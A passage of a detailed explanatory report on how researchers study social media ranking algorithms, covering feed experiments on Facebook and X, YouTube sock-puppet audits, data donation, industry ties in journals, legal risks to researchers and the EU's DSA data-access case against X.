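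The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) compared the experiments' results with the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which has been about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) over 40 years. The estimated effect was below 0.03 standard deviations in all three experiments. But the surveys measured attitudes after only about six weeks on average, and each experiment changed one person's feed while that person's friends and family mostly kept theirs. Allowing for these and other differences, Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would detect. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, which would be more than half of the 40-year rise.

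Cunningham doubts that social media contributed that much. American polarisation began rising about twenty years before social media existed, it grew fastest among groups that used the internet least, and many other countries show no similar trend. He argues that the experiments provide little evidence either way about social media's contribution. They are good evidence that changing people's feeds for a few months during an election campaign won't make Americans noticeably less hostile to the other party. This is useful because critics of Facebook, including Haugen, had suggested chronological feeds as a remedy.

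Even a much longer experiment of this kind would miss some effects. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, note that the 2020 studies could not measure how ranking changes what people post, as Facebook's 2018 formula reportedly did for one Polish party. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and each experiment changed the feeds of far too few of them to give politicians and publishers a reason to behave differently.

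Taking something away may also not undo the effect it has already had. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources because increasing it would have raised ethical concerns, and they accept that an increase might have had a larger effect. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), researchers who later ran an experiment on X without the company suspected at the outset that an algorithm continues to affect users' behaviour after it is switched off.

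### Industry ties in leading journals

Few joint projects have had an official observer, and many of the links between academics and platforms are harder to see. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for these links in 295 papers about social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, been employed there, or worked with those companies' staff. They counted a paper as having a "disclosable tie" if any author had such a link within the period the journal's rules covered, three to five years.

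They found ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the published article in only 20%. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration.

Industry ties were also common among editors and reviewers. Of the papers that had an academic editor, about a third had one with a recent industry tie, and none of the articles disclosed this. Of the 82 peer reviewers whose names were public, 30% had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no connection to industry at any stage, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones. That assumption is hard to check, and reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual.

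The true number of ties could still be higher. Meta and Google announce many of their research awards, but companies also make gifts that neither side publicises. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

A paper with a tie can still be correct, and it may not even be about the company concerned. For example, a new study of Twitter counts as tied if one of its ten authors wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee two years ago. More worryingly, ties varied with what researchers chose to study. The team sorted the papers into five subjects according to the works they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure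 affects what spreads. This is roughly what we would expect to see if companies wanted academics to concentrate on users' mistakes rather than the design of the product.

The same pattern could appear even if funding had never changed anyone's mind. Companies may choose scientists who already study users, or scientists may attract companies' interest after becoming well known. Access to data could also contribute, because a researcher can test reactions to headlines in a survey but may need a platform's cooperation to study its design, and the company can refuse. Papers with more authors are also more likely to include someone with ties to a company, so a difference in team size between subjects would produce some of the gap. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot determine what caused the pattern with their method. A better test would be to follow the same researchers before and after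 they received money, or to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

Companies can skew a field even if they only pick researchers who already suit them. If a platform funds ten academics who study users but not ten who study ranking, the funded group can hire more staff and publish more papers, even though nobody has changed subject. Papers in the sample with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage and policy documents, though the reasons are unclear.

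Avoiding the companies altogether would not fix this. *It's the Algorithm*, a comparison of ways to reduce misinformation, concludes that researchers have put too much effort into informing users and too little into changing algorithms. It also calls studies designed jointly with platforms vital to understanding how ranking affects society.

### The Instagram data pilot

Meta gave up more control in a pilot it announced in January 2024 with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit. The pilot lets academics use Instagram data to study the well-being of teenagers and young adults. It had room for about five to seven projects, according to the center's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*.

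The Center and a board of academics choose the projects, and Meta has no say over the researchers or their questions. The studies are based on the Registered Reports model, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before anyone has results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. This prevents Meta or a journal from withholding a study because its findings are awkward or dull. The academics also decide which questions come first, a choice Wagner thought Meta had steered in 2020.

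Meta still decides which data to offer. Mediastreet reports that researchers can get up to six months of access to information such as how much a teenager uses Instagram, how many accounts they follow and which settings they use. Meta withholds demographic details and the contents of users' posts, comments and messages. The missing demographics are a minor problem because researchers can ask participants how old they are. Researchers have to recruit those participants and get their consent themselves, according to the Association of Population Centers' *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot* (2024).

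A bigger limit is that outside researchers cannot change the ranking. They cannot tell from records alone whether Instagram makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

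## What can outsiders learn without inside access?

Researchers who can't get a company's cooperation, or don't want it, have four main ways to study a live recommender system. They can run test accounts, collect records from users, compare two feeds that a platform already offers, or use a browser extension to rearrange a feed after the platform has sent it. They choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval. But they have to recruit their own participants, and the company can often block their access.

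### Test accounts on YouTube

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the recommender shows each one. The researchers decide what each account watches, so they know its whole history, which they could not know for a real person.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 such accounts for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The team then recorded the account's home page and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for twenty videos.

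The home page largely matched each account's training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Slant changed much less along the trail than the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" suggests. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

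The team also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts were recommended at least one of their videos. The last figure is higher largely because it covers a whole trail of recommendations. If 2% of recommendations are problematic, about a third of twenty-video trails will contain at least one. The list was broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon.

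The accounts always accepted the next suggestion, but real people don't always do that. If an account ends up watching partisan videos, that doesn't prove YouTube is to blame, because a person with the same tastes might have found worse ones without recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then replayed the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar,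 or take a random one from the home page. The team defined the user's preference as a difference:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

Suppose the person's videos average 0.20 on a partisanship scale and those of the account following the sidebar average 0.12. The preference is then 0.08, and the recommender has pulled the viewer towards the centre. If the second figure were 0.25, the preference would be negative, and the recommender would have pushed the viewer further out. (These figures are invented.)

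In the experiment, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the people they had imitated. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar, though a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

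This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was radicalising the typical viewer in early 2023, when the team ran the accounts. It is not evidence about the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The browsing records came only from desktop computers, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had presumably recommended some of the replayed videos to the person, so the history doesn't reflect preference alone.

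The two audits are compatible, because a recommender can show a third of accounts something from a conspiracy channel and still be a moderating influence on people who would otherwise seek out such channels.

Outsiders can also use test accounts to study countries and languages that companies may check less often. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran test accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with the language set to Kyrgyz, and recorded what YouTube recommended.

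### Records donated by users

Data donation lets researchers study real users instead of invented ones. In the simplest method, users donate an export file, a copy of their own records that many platforms let them download and that European privacy law entitles them to. TikTok's file lists the videos someone has watched and when, on both phones and computers. In 2024 Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology and colleagues published an analysis of files from 347 TikTok users. The files covered 9.2 million videos, or about 26,500 per person, far more than a survey could collect.

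However, the company decides what goes into the file. A list of videos doesn't include the scores that put them in the feed, or the videos that were considered but not selected. Donors must also find the file, request it, wait for it and trust a stranger with it, so they may differ from other users.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to install a browser extension that records the feed as it appears. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched one in 2020, RegretsReporter, which volunteers used to flag YouTube videos they wished they hadn't seen. Mozilla's 2021 report drew on 37,380 volunteers and 3,362 flagged videos, and its main finding was that 71% of the flagged videos had come from recommendations.

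Recommendations drive over 70% of what people watch on YouTube, according to a press report that Haroon and colleagues cite, so the 71% figure is about what we would expect if recommended videos were no worse than the rest. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is a better comparison. But more than nine in ten volunteers never flagged anything, and people who install a tool for reporting regrets probably expect to have some.

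Mozilla's 2022 follow-up, by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, had a stronger design. The extension gave 22,722 people a button for rejecting a video and randomly assigned what the button did. It sent YouTube a "Not interested" signal for some people, a different kind of feedback for others, and nothing for a control group. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

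*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), a sock-puppet audit of the same controls, found that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page. The two teams measured unwanted videos differently, but user behaviour probably also helps explain why their results differ. Each artificial account pressed its button repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos occasionally and otherwise watched what they liked. The audit shows what the button can do for a very persistent user, but Mozilla's result is a better guide to what most people get from it.

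### Comparing two live feeds

Outsiders can't tell from a record of one feed what a different ranking would have put there. On Twitter, they could collect both the engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one, because users could choose between them.

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while Twitter's API supplied the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

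Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the other side, and the political ones left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

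One remedy is to ask people what they want and rank tweets by their answers. When the team re-sorted the same tweets this way, the result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because participants had marked down tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been polite tweets from opponents.

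Milli and colleagues captured only one moment, so they could not tell whether people's reactions lasted, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling past them. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

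Some people had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected how strongly people disliked the other party.

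Part of the explanation seems to be whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Users new to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds even if the users later went back to chronological order. That may be why the 2020 election studies found no change in attitudes when they took the algorithm away.

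The evidence for the rightward shift comes from the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. They were older and more educated than the others and had deliberately avoided the algorithm, so switching feeds might affect other people differently. Gauthier and colleagues also had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used, which X could have checked in its logs. Among the minority who ran the team's extension, 89% were on their assigned feed.

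This design works only where a platform offers two feeds. The DSA's rule on feeds without profiling should let researchers try the design on other services in Europe. They would learn the effect of the whole ranking system, but not which part caused it. 404 Media (2026) reports that a study comparing X's feed with its users' values found more "ragebait" in the feeds of people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that are still unclear.

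### Re-ranking feeds with a browser extension

Outsiders can test the effect of one part of a feed by changing it themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American election campaign and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025.

Their extension intercepted the posts that X sent to a participant's browser and passed them to the team's server. There, a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four of them, the server moved it far down the feed. This added about three seconds when someone first opened X. In a parallel experiment, the team added such posts to participants' feeds instead, taking them from other participants' feeds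 because it didn't have access to all the posts on X.

The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Participants who saw fewer of the posts then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

Piccardi and colleagues equated each change with about three years of the long-term American trend. That comparison makes the effect sound larger and more durable than a ten-day study can establish. The 95% interval for the warmer feelings was also wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the team wanted. The team found no significant change in engagement.

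Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for better ranking algorithms and tested three of the entries, plus two of their own that Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. The extension ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, and the final sample had 9,386 people. One algorithm raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and lowered posts with insults or outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

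Together, the five algorithms reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. If that rise is real, X was passing up a change that would have slightly helped both its business and its users' politics.

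Despite the benefits, people reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, especially if they got the extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extra news also didn't measurably improve their knowledge of current affairs.

The team tested ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effects and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The polarisation result is therefore modest evidence on its own, but it is easier to believe because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar shift.

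An extension can rearrange only what the platform sends, which in this experiment was the top 30 to 50 items. It also doesn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. And, like the 2020 election studies, it reaches too few people to change what politicians and creators post.

Recruitment is expensive too. The team had budgeted $20 for each person who installed the extension, but adverts cost $50 to $90 per installation, according to Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. Recruiting the 15,000 users it wanted through adverts would have cost $750,000 to $1.35 million instead of $300,000, so the team turned to market research firms. Over 17,000 people eventually installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey.

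Bluesky avoids several of these problems because it lets outsiders build entire feeds. Northwestern University researchers built one there that cut exposure to toxic posts. They compared it with a chronological feed and an engagement-based one, analysing some 20 million posts over two months. But they also built the engagement-based feed themselves, to resemble those of X and Meta, so the comparison can't prove that their design would beat the real ones.

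### Rare harms and small groups

All these methods work best on content that is common in a feed, such as political posts. Suppose that 1 in every 2,000 recommendations on a video platform promotes self-harm. A team that runs 100 test accounts, each watching 200 videos, would see 20,000 videos in total and could expect to find only 10 cases.

If the team does find 10, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18. The true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,100, so the team could not tell whether a safety change had cut the harm by a third. If five of the accounts posed as thirteen-year-old girls, they would watch only 1,000 videos between them. They would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing, even if their feeds were as harmful as everyone else's.

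More accounts would reduce the margin of error. To get it down to 10% either way, the team would need about 384 cases, and so around 770,000 videos. That is feasible on YouTube, where Haroon and colleagues' accounts watched 5.4 million videos after their training.

Even a huge audit can miss harm that is concentrated in a few people's feeds. An average of one harmful video in 2,000 could mean that 99% of users never see one, while one in 20 videos shown to the other 1% is harmful. If the team's 100 accounts were a random sample of users, there would be a 37% chance that none belonged to that 1%. The chance of missing these users may be higher in practice, because the team has to invent the accounts' viewing histories and doesn't know which ones lead to that kind of feed.

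Hosseinmardi and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Only 1.12% of the histories in their sample were mainly far-right, and they found enough of them because Nielsen had tracked nearly 88,000 people. No comparable panel covers what teenagers see in phone apps, but a platform's logs do. If ten million teenagers each watch 200 recommended videos a day and 1 in 2,000 is harmful, the logs record a million harmful recommendations daily and who received each one. Somebody would still have to classify the videos, but the sample would be large enough.

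### What X's published code leaves out

Outsiders may still need these methods when a platform publishes its ranking code. X said in 2023 that its release would let outsiders work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. Solomon Messing, whose analysis appears in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake.

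Bekavac and Mayer traced the thirteen gaps in the September 2025 version. They also sorted its components by how much a reader can learn about them, and the examples in the table are theirs.

| Component | What the code reveals | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An account's reputation score | The formula and its settings | Nothing needed to reconstruct the calculation |
| The penalty for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | The score is multiplied by 0.75 by default | The value X really uses |
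| Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts | Which labels the ranking system receives | How Grok chooses them |
| "Evergreen" posts | The name of an internal list | What is on the list and how posts get there |

The parts that matter most for filtering and ranking tend to be the least visible. The code can also mislead, because it contains 36 references to settings from the 2023 system that no longer affect the feed. A reader could easily mistake one for a live rule.

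X published a new system in January 2026, built around technology from Grok, but left out the weights, citing security. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that the training data and the final model are also missing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release offers a pretence of transparency and doesn't make real auditing possible.

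PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk promised a new version every four weeks, with notes on the changes. Regular releases would be useful even with the gaps, because researchers could match a change in people's feeds to a change in the code. But in mid-May the public repository contained only two sets of changes, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis written largely by language models. X may have missed its schedule or merged several updates into one.

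Outsiders could check whether X runs the published code by running that code on the posts available to a volunteer and comparing the resulting order with the volunteer's real feed. But without the weights and the full model, they would learn very little from a mismatch.

X's security argument has some merit. Damon McCoy of New York University warned in NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk’s plan to open source the twitter algorithm won’t solve anything* that bad actors were already probing the system and that revealing too much could help them. Much of the commentary on the 2025 code was advice on getting posts seen by more people. Anyone who learned in 2023 how much more a reply counted than a like had good reason to provoke replies.

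A spammer can learn roughly what works by posting a lot and watching the results, but an auditor needs the exact values. This is a reason to show the weights and spam rules to selected auditors in private rather than keep them from everyone.

### Lawsuits, bans and visas

Test accounts, like scraping, often break a platform's terms of service. In the United States, researchers once feared being prosecuted for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. That risk has shrunk since 2020, when a federal judge ruled that academics would not commit a crime by creating fake job-seeker profiles, even if a website's terms forbade them. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

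McCoy had first-hand experience of this. He and Laura Edelson ran the NYU Ad Observatory, which used volunteers' browser extensions to collect the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020 and closed the researchers' accounts in August 2021, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle. It said that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obliged it to act. The agency replied that the settlement did not prevent research in the public interest. Facebook never sued, but its actions made the team's work much harder.

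AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, abandoned its study of Instagram without a court case. Some 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension to record their Instagram feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. These made up 21% of the posts from the accounts AlgorithmWatch monitored, but 30% of those that volunteers saw. Facebook disputed the method. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and, by the group's account, threatened "more formal engagement". AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data, so nobody can check the finding against the original records. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

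In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of scraping posts and improperly using a commercial data tool, and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of 2025. The dismissal did not establish a general right to scrape, because it was based largely on X's attempt to recover losses caused by what CCDH had published.

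The American government has added a different kind of risk. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA. Ahmed is British but lives legally in the United States. He sued, and within days a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him.

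The same month, Reuters reported that the department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. None of the five was a typical academic, but much of the research in this field takes place at American universities, where a foreign doctoral student could reasonably choose a safer subject.

### A legal safe harbour

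In 2022 lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a safe harbour, a law to protect researchers and journalists from being sued or prosecuted for certain ways of studying platforms. It would cover collecting public posts automatically, gathering data that users donate, and using research accounts. To qualify, a project would have to inform the public about a matter of public concern and protect people's privacy.

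The case for such a law rests mainly on the imbalance between platforms and researchers. AlgorithmWatch could not afford to find out whether Facebook would have won in court, while Facebook lost nothing by raising the possibility of a lawsuit. A company can also object only to unflattering research, even when flattering research uses the same methods. In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had broken the DSA by banning eligible researchers from scraping public data. That finding gives some researchers in Europe a similar protection.

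The strongest objection is privacy. A volunteer can agree to share a feed, but the friends whose posts appear in it have not agreed, and Cambridge Analytica's data came from an academic's quiz. The Ad Observatory reduced this problem by collecting adverts but not friends' posts. A law could require researchers to limit collection in a similar way, and remove protection from anyone who sells the data or uses it for political targeting. It would also have to define "researcher" broadly enough to include AlgorithmWatch and CCDH, which are not universities, without including every marketing firm that calls its work research.

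A safe harbour against lawsuits would not stop a company from blocking researchers by technical means. In September 2021 The Markup, an American news site that paid people to share their Facebook feeds, reported that Facebook had changed its pages' code in a way that blocked automated data collection. Legislators could forbid deliberate obstruction, but platforms change their code all the time, and researchers would struggle to prove that a particular change was aimed at them.

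## What public data must platforms open to researchers?

Since 2023, researchers in the EU have had a legal claim to data that companies once shared only voluntarily. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers any data that are "publicly accessible in their online interface", without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. In principle, this restores much of the access researchers lost when Twitter and Facebook closed their older tools.

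### Who qualifies, and for which data

A researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure and request only the data the project needs. Researchers do not need a university post, since the article expressly includes people at non-profit bodies. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that the Commission also forbids platforms from refusing people just because they are unaffiliated or work outside the EU.

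Researchers must use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling explain the dispute over that word using the example of an American researcher who wants to study information operations against elections in several countries, including some in the EU. Under X's reading, the project would not qualify because it is not exclusively about the EU and because it examines what bad actors do on X rather than how X works. The Commission reads "solely" as limiting what researchers use the data for, not how widely they may look. Posts about an election elsewhere can help explain a threat to a European one, so the American would qualify under this reading. It is unclear whether everything the project publishes would have to concern risks in the EU.

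The law does not define "publicly accessible". The term clearly covers counts of likes, comments and reposts, the examples given in Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Platforms have largely decided for themselves whether it covers posts from small accounts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research API. Bekavac and Palmieri want the term to include everything a platform recommends to its users and all the metadata it sends to their devices.

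That would cover a holiday video by someone with 80 followers if Instagram put it in strangers' feeds, and that person might not want it in a research database. Bekavac and Palmieri would protect such people through rules on how researchers handle the data. They give less weight to X's own confidentiality claims, because X was selling equivalent access.

The platform decides whether an applicant meets the conditions, so it judges requests from people who may be trying to show that its product does harm.

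### Applying to X

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X in breach of the DSA, describes how X handled applications after it introduced an online form in November 2023. A non-profit applicant had to name its organisation, explain how its project related to systemic risks, list its funding, including amounts and "indirect" sources, and describe its mission, board members, officers and earlier research. The form also asked about the organisation's members, shareholders and grant recipients. Researchers told the Commission they worried that X was using the answers to map who funds the field, and X had recently sued some of its critics.

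An X employee compared the application with an internal checklist, in which the company had underlined the word "solely". If the project looked legitimate, the employee asked for more information. X wanted applicants to reply within two weeks but repeatedly took more than a month to answer them, Marsh and Seiling report. Only three employees reviewed applications, and all had other duties. X gave successful applicants free use of the "Pro" tier of its API and gave the others a reason too vague to contest.

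One researcher who succeeded had deliberately written a proposal that would be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project was about misinformation in the context of elections rather than in general. This counts as an approval in the statistics, although X's criteria had narrowed the research before it began.

### How many applications succeed

X received 143 applications between 9 November and the end of December 2023, and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Some applications were still under review then, so X had not necessarily refused all the rest.

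More recent figures come from the *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, a survey in which researchers report the outcomes of their requests. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a March 2026 talk by two project members, who reported that X had rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters.

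The tracker relies on volunteers, and its organisers set it up because they were hearing more complaints about refusals and delays. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a survey, which could make every platform look worse than it is. But that would not easily explain the large difference between X and TikTok, which is probably real even though the true rates could be quite different from 75%.

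Platforms now also tell the EU how many requests they receive and approve. These figures should include researchers who don't know about the tracker, but they come from companies with an incentive to look cooperative. X supplied the data behind the 4.7% figure in reply to a formal request from the Commission, which can fine companies for incorrect answers. The figure is therefore unlikely to reflect exaggeration by activists, though it covers only the first six months of a new process.

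A high approval rate also reveals little about what researchers receive. TikTok accepts most applicants, yet its API leaves out some public videos.

### The Commission's decision against X

The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later. *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (The Star, 2026) reports that this was the first fine under the DSA. Of the total, €40 million was for research access, and the rest was for the blue checkmark and X's archive of adverts. Most of what outsiders know about the Commission's reasoning comes from a partly redacted copy of the decision, which Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026 as evidence of European censorship.

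Price was the main problem at first. Until November 2023, researchers' only effective route to X's data was its commercial API. The free tier returned no posts, and the European Commission judged the $100 tier too small for meaningful research. Over a hundred known research projects, some of them EU-funded, stopped after X introduced these prices. X told the Commission that researchers could have asked for free access through a general help address, but none of the researchers it interviewed had known about it. Under the Commission's decision, a platform cannot leave researchers with a paid service as their only option.

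After X introduced a free scheme, it rejected applicants who should have qualified. The Commission listed twelve applications that X had rejected as not "solely" about systemic risks, although they appeared to meet the test. X also refused at least two researchers only because they worked outside the EU, and one of them had already spent four months answering its questions. X cited data protection, but the Commission replied that X was responsible for complying with the GDPR when it sent data abroad.

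The researchers X approved got no more access than a paying customer could buy. The Commission judged their quotas too low but dropped an objection to how long the access lasted.

X argued that it had struck a reasonable balance without any guidance from the Commission on what the article required. This argument has some merit, since people still disagree about what counts as public data. But the law's vague wording can't explain why applicants waited more than a month for a reply.

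The decision also covers scraping, which X's terms prohibited without its written consent. X said it had legitimate reasons not to allow indiscriminate scraping, but the Commission ruled that a contractual ban on independent access is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". It reasoned that qualifying researchers do not have to ask permission first, because waiting for an answer could itself be an undue delay. X may still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they qualify before continuing. They must also follow data protection law. The ruling does not help people who scrape for commercial purposes or study smaller platforms.

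X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up an action plan. In June the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national Coordinators, called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan in July, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. The table compares the Commission's demands, as listed by Marsh and Seiling, with the commitments described by Bekavac and Palmieri.

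| What the Commission demanded | What X agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Stop applying overly strict eligibility rules | Change its screening so that it doesn't exclude eligible researchers by mistake |
| Give free API access without undue delay | Charge nothing and process applications much faster |
| Let researchers request higher quotas | Provide "appropriate volumes of data" |
| Stop using contracts to ban independent collection | State in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually barred from scraping public data |

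Nobody has defined "appropriate volumes". The promise on scraping also doesn't amount to a right to scrape, because X could still block researchers with technical barriers. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an external audit. If the auditor checks only that X has a form and a fee waiver, the company could pass while supplying poor data. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see.

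X also disputes how the Commission conducted the case, saying that tight restrictions on viewing and quoting the evidence undermined its defence. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*, expected EU judges to examine that complaint. If a court annulled the decision for procedural reasons, the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) would lose much of its force even if it was correct.

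### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A company can contest preliminary findings or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision.

It is hard to tell whether the European Commission is still pursuing its finding on research access in the Meta case. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding, but they cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It also adopted two decisions closing parts of the investigation. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists several parts that continue,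 including one about real-time tools that let outsiders monitor elections, as CrowdTangle once did. The finding on research access is neither among the commitments nor on that list.

In June 2025 the Commission made commitments offered by AliExpress, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, legally binding, including one to give researchers access to public data. The Commission can fine a company for breaking such a commitment. How much researchers gain may depend on whether they apply, since few have shown much interest in shopping sites.

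### Democracy Reporting International v X

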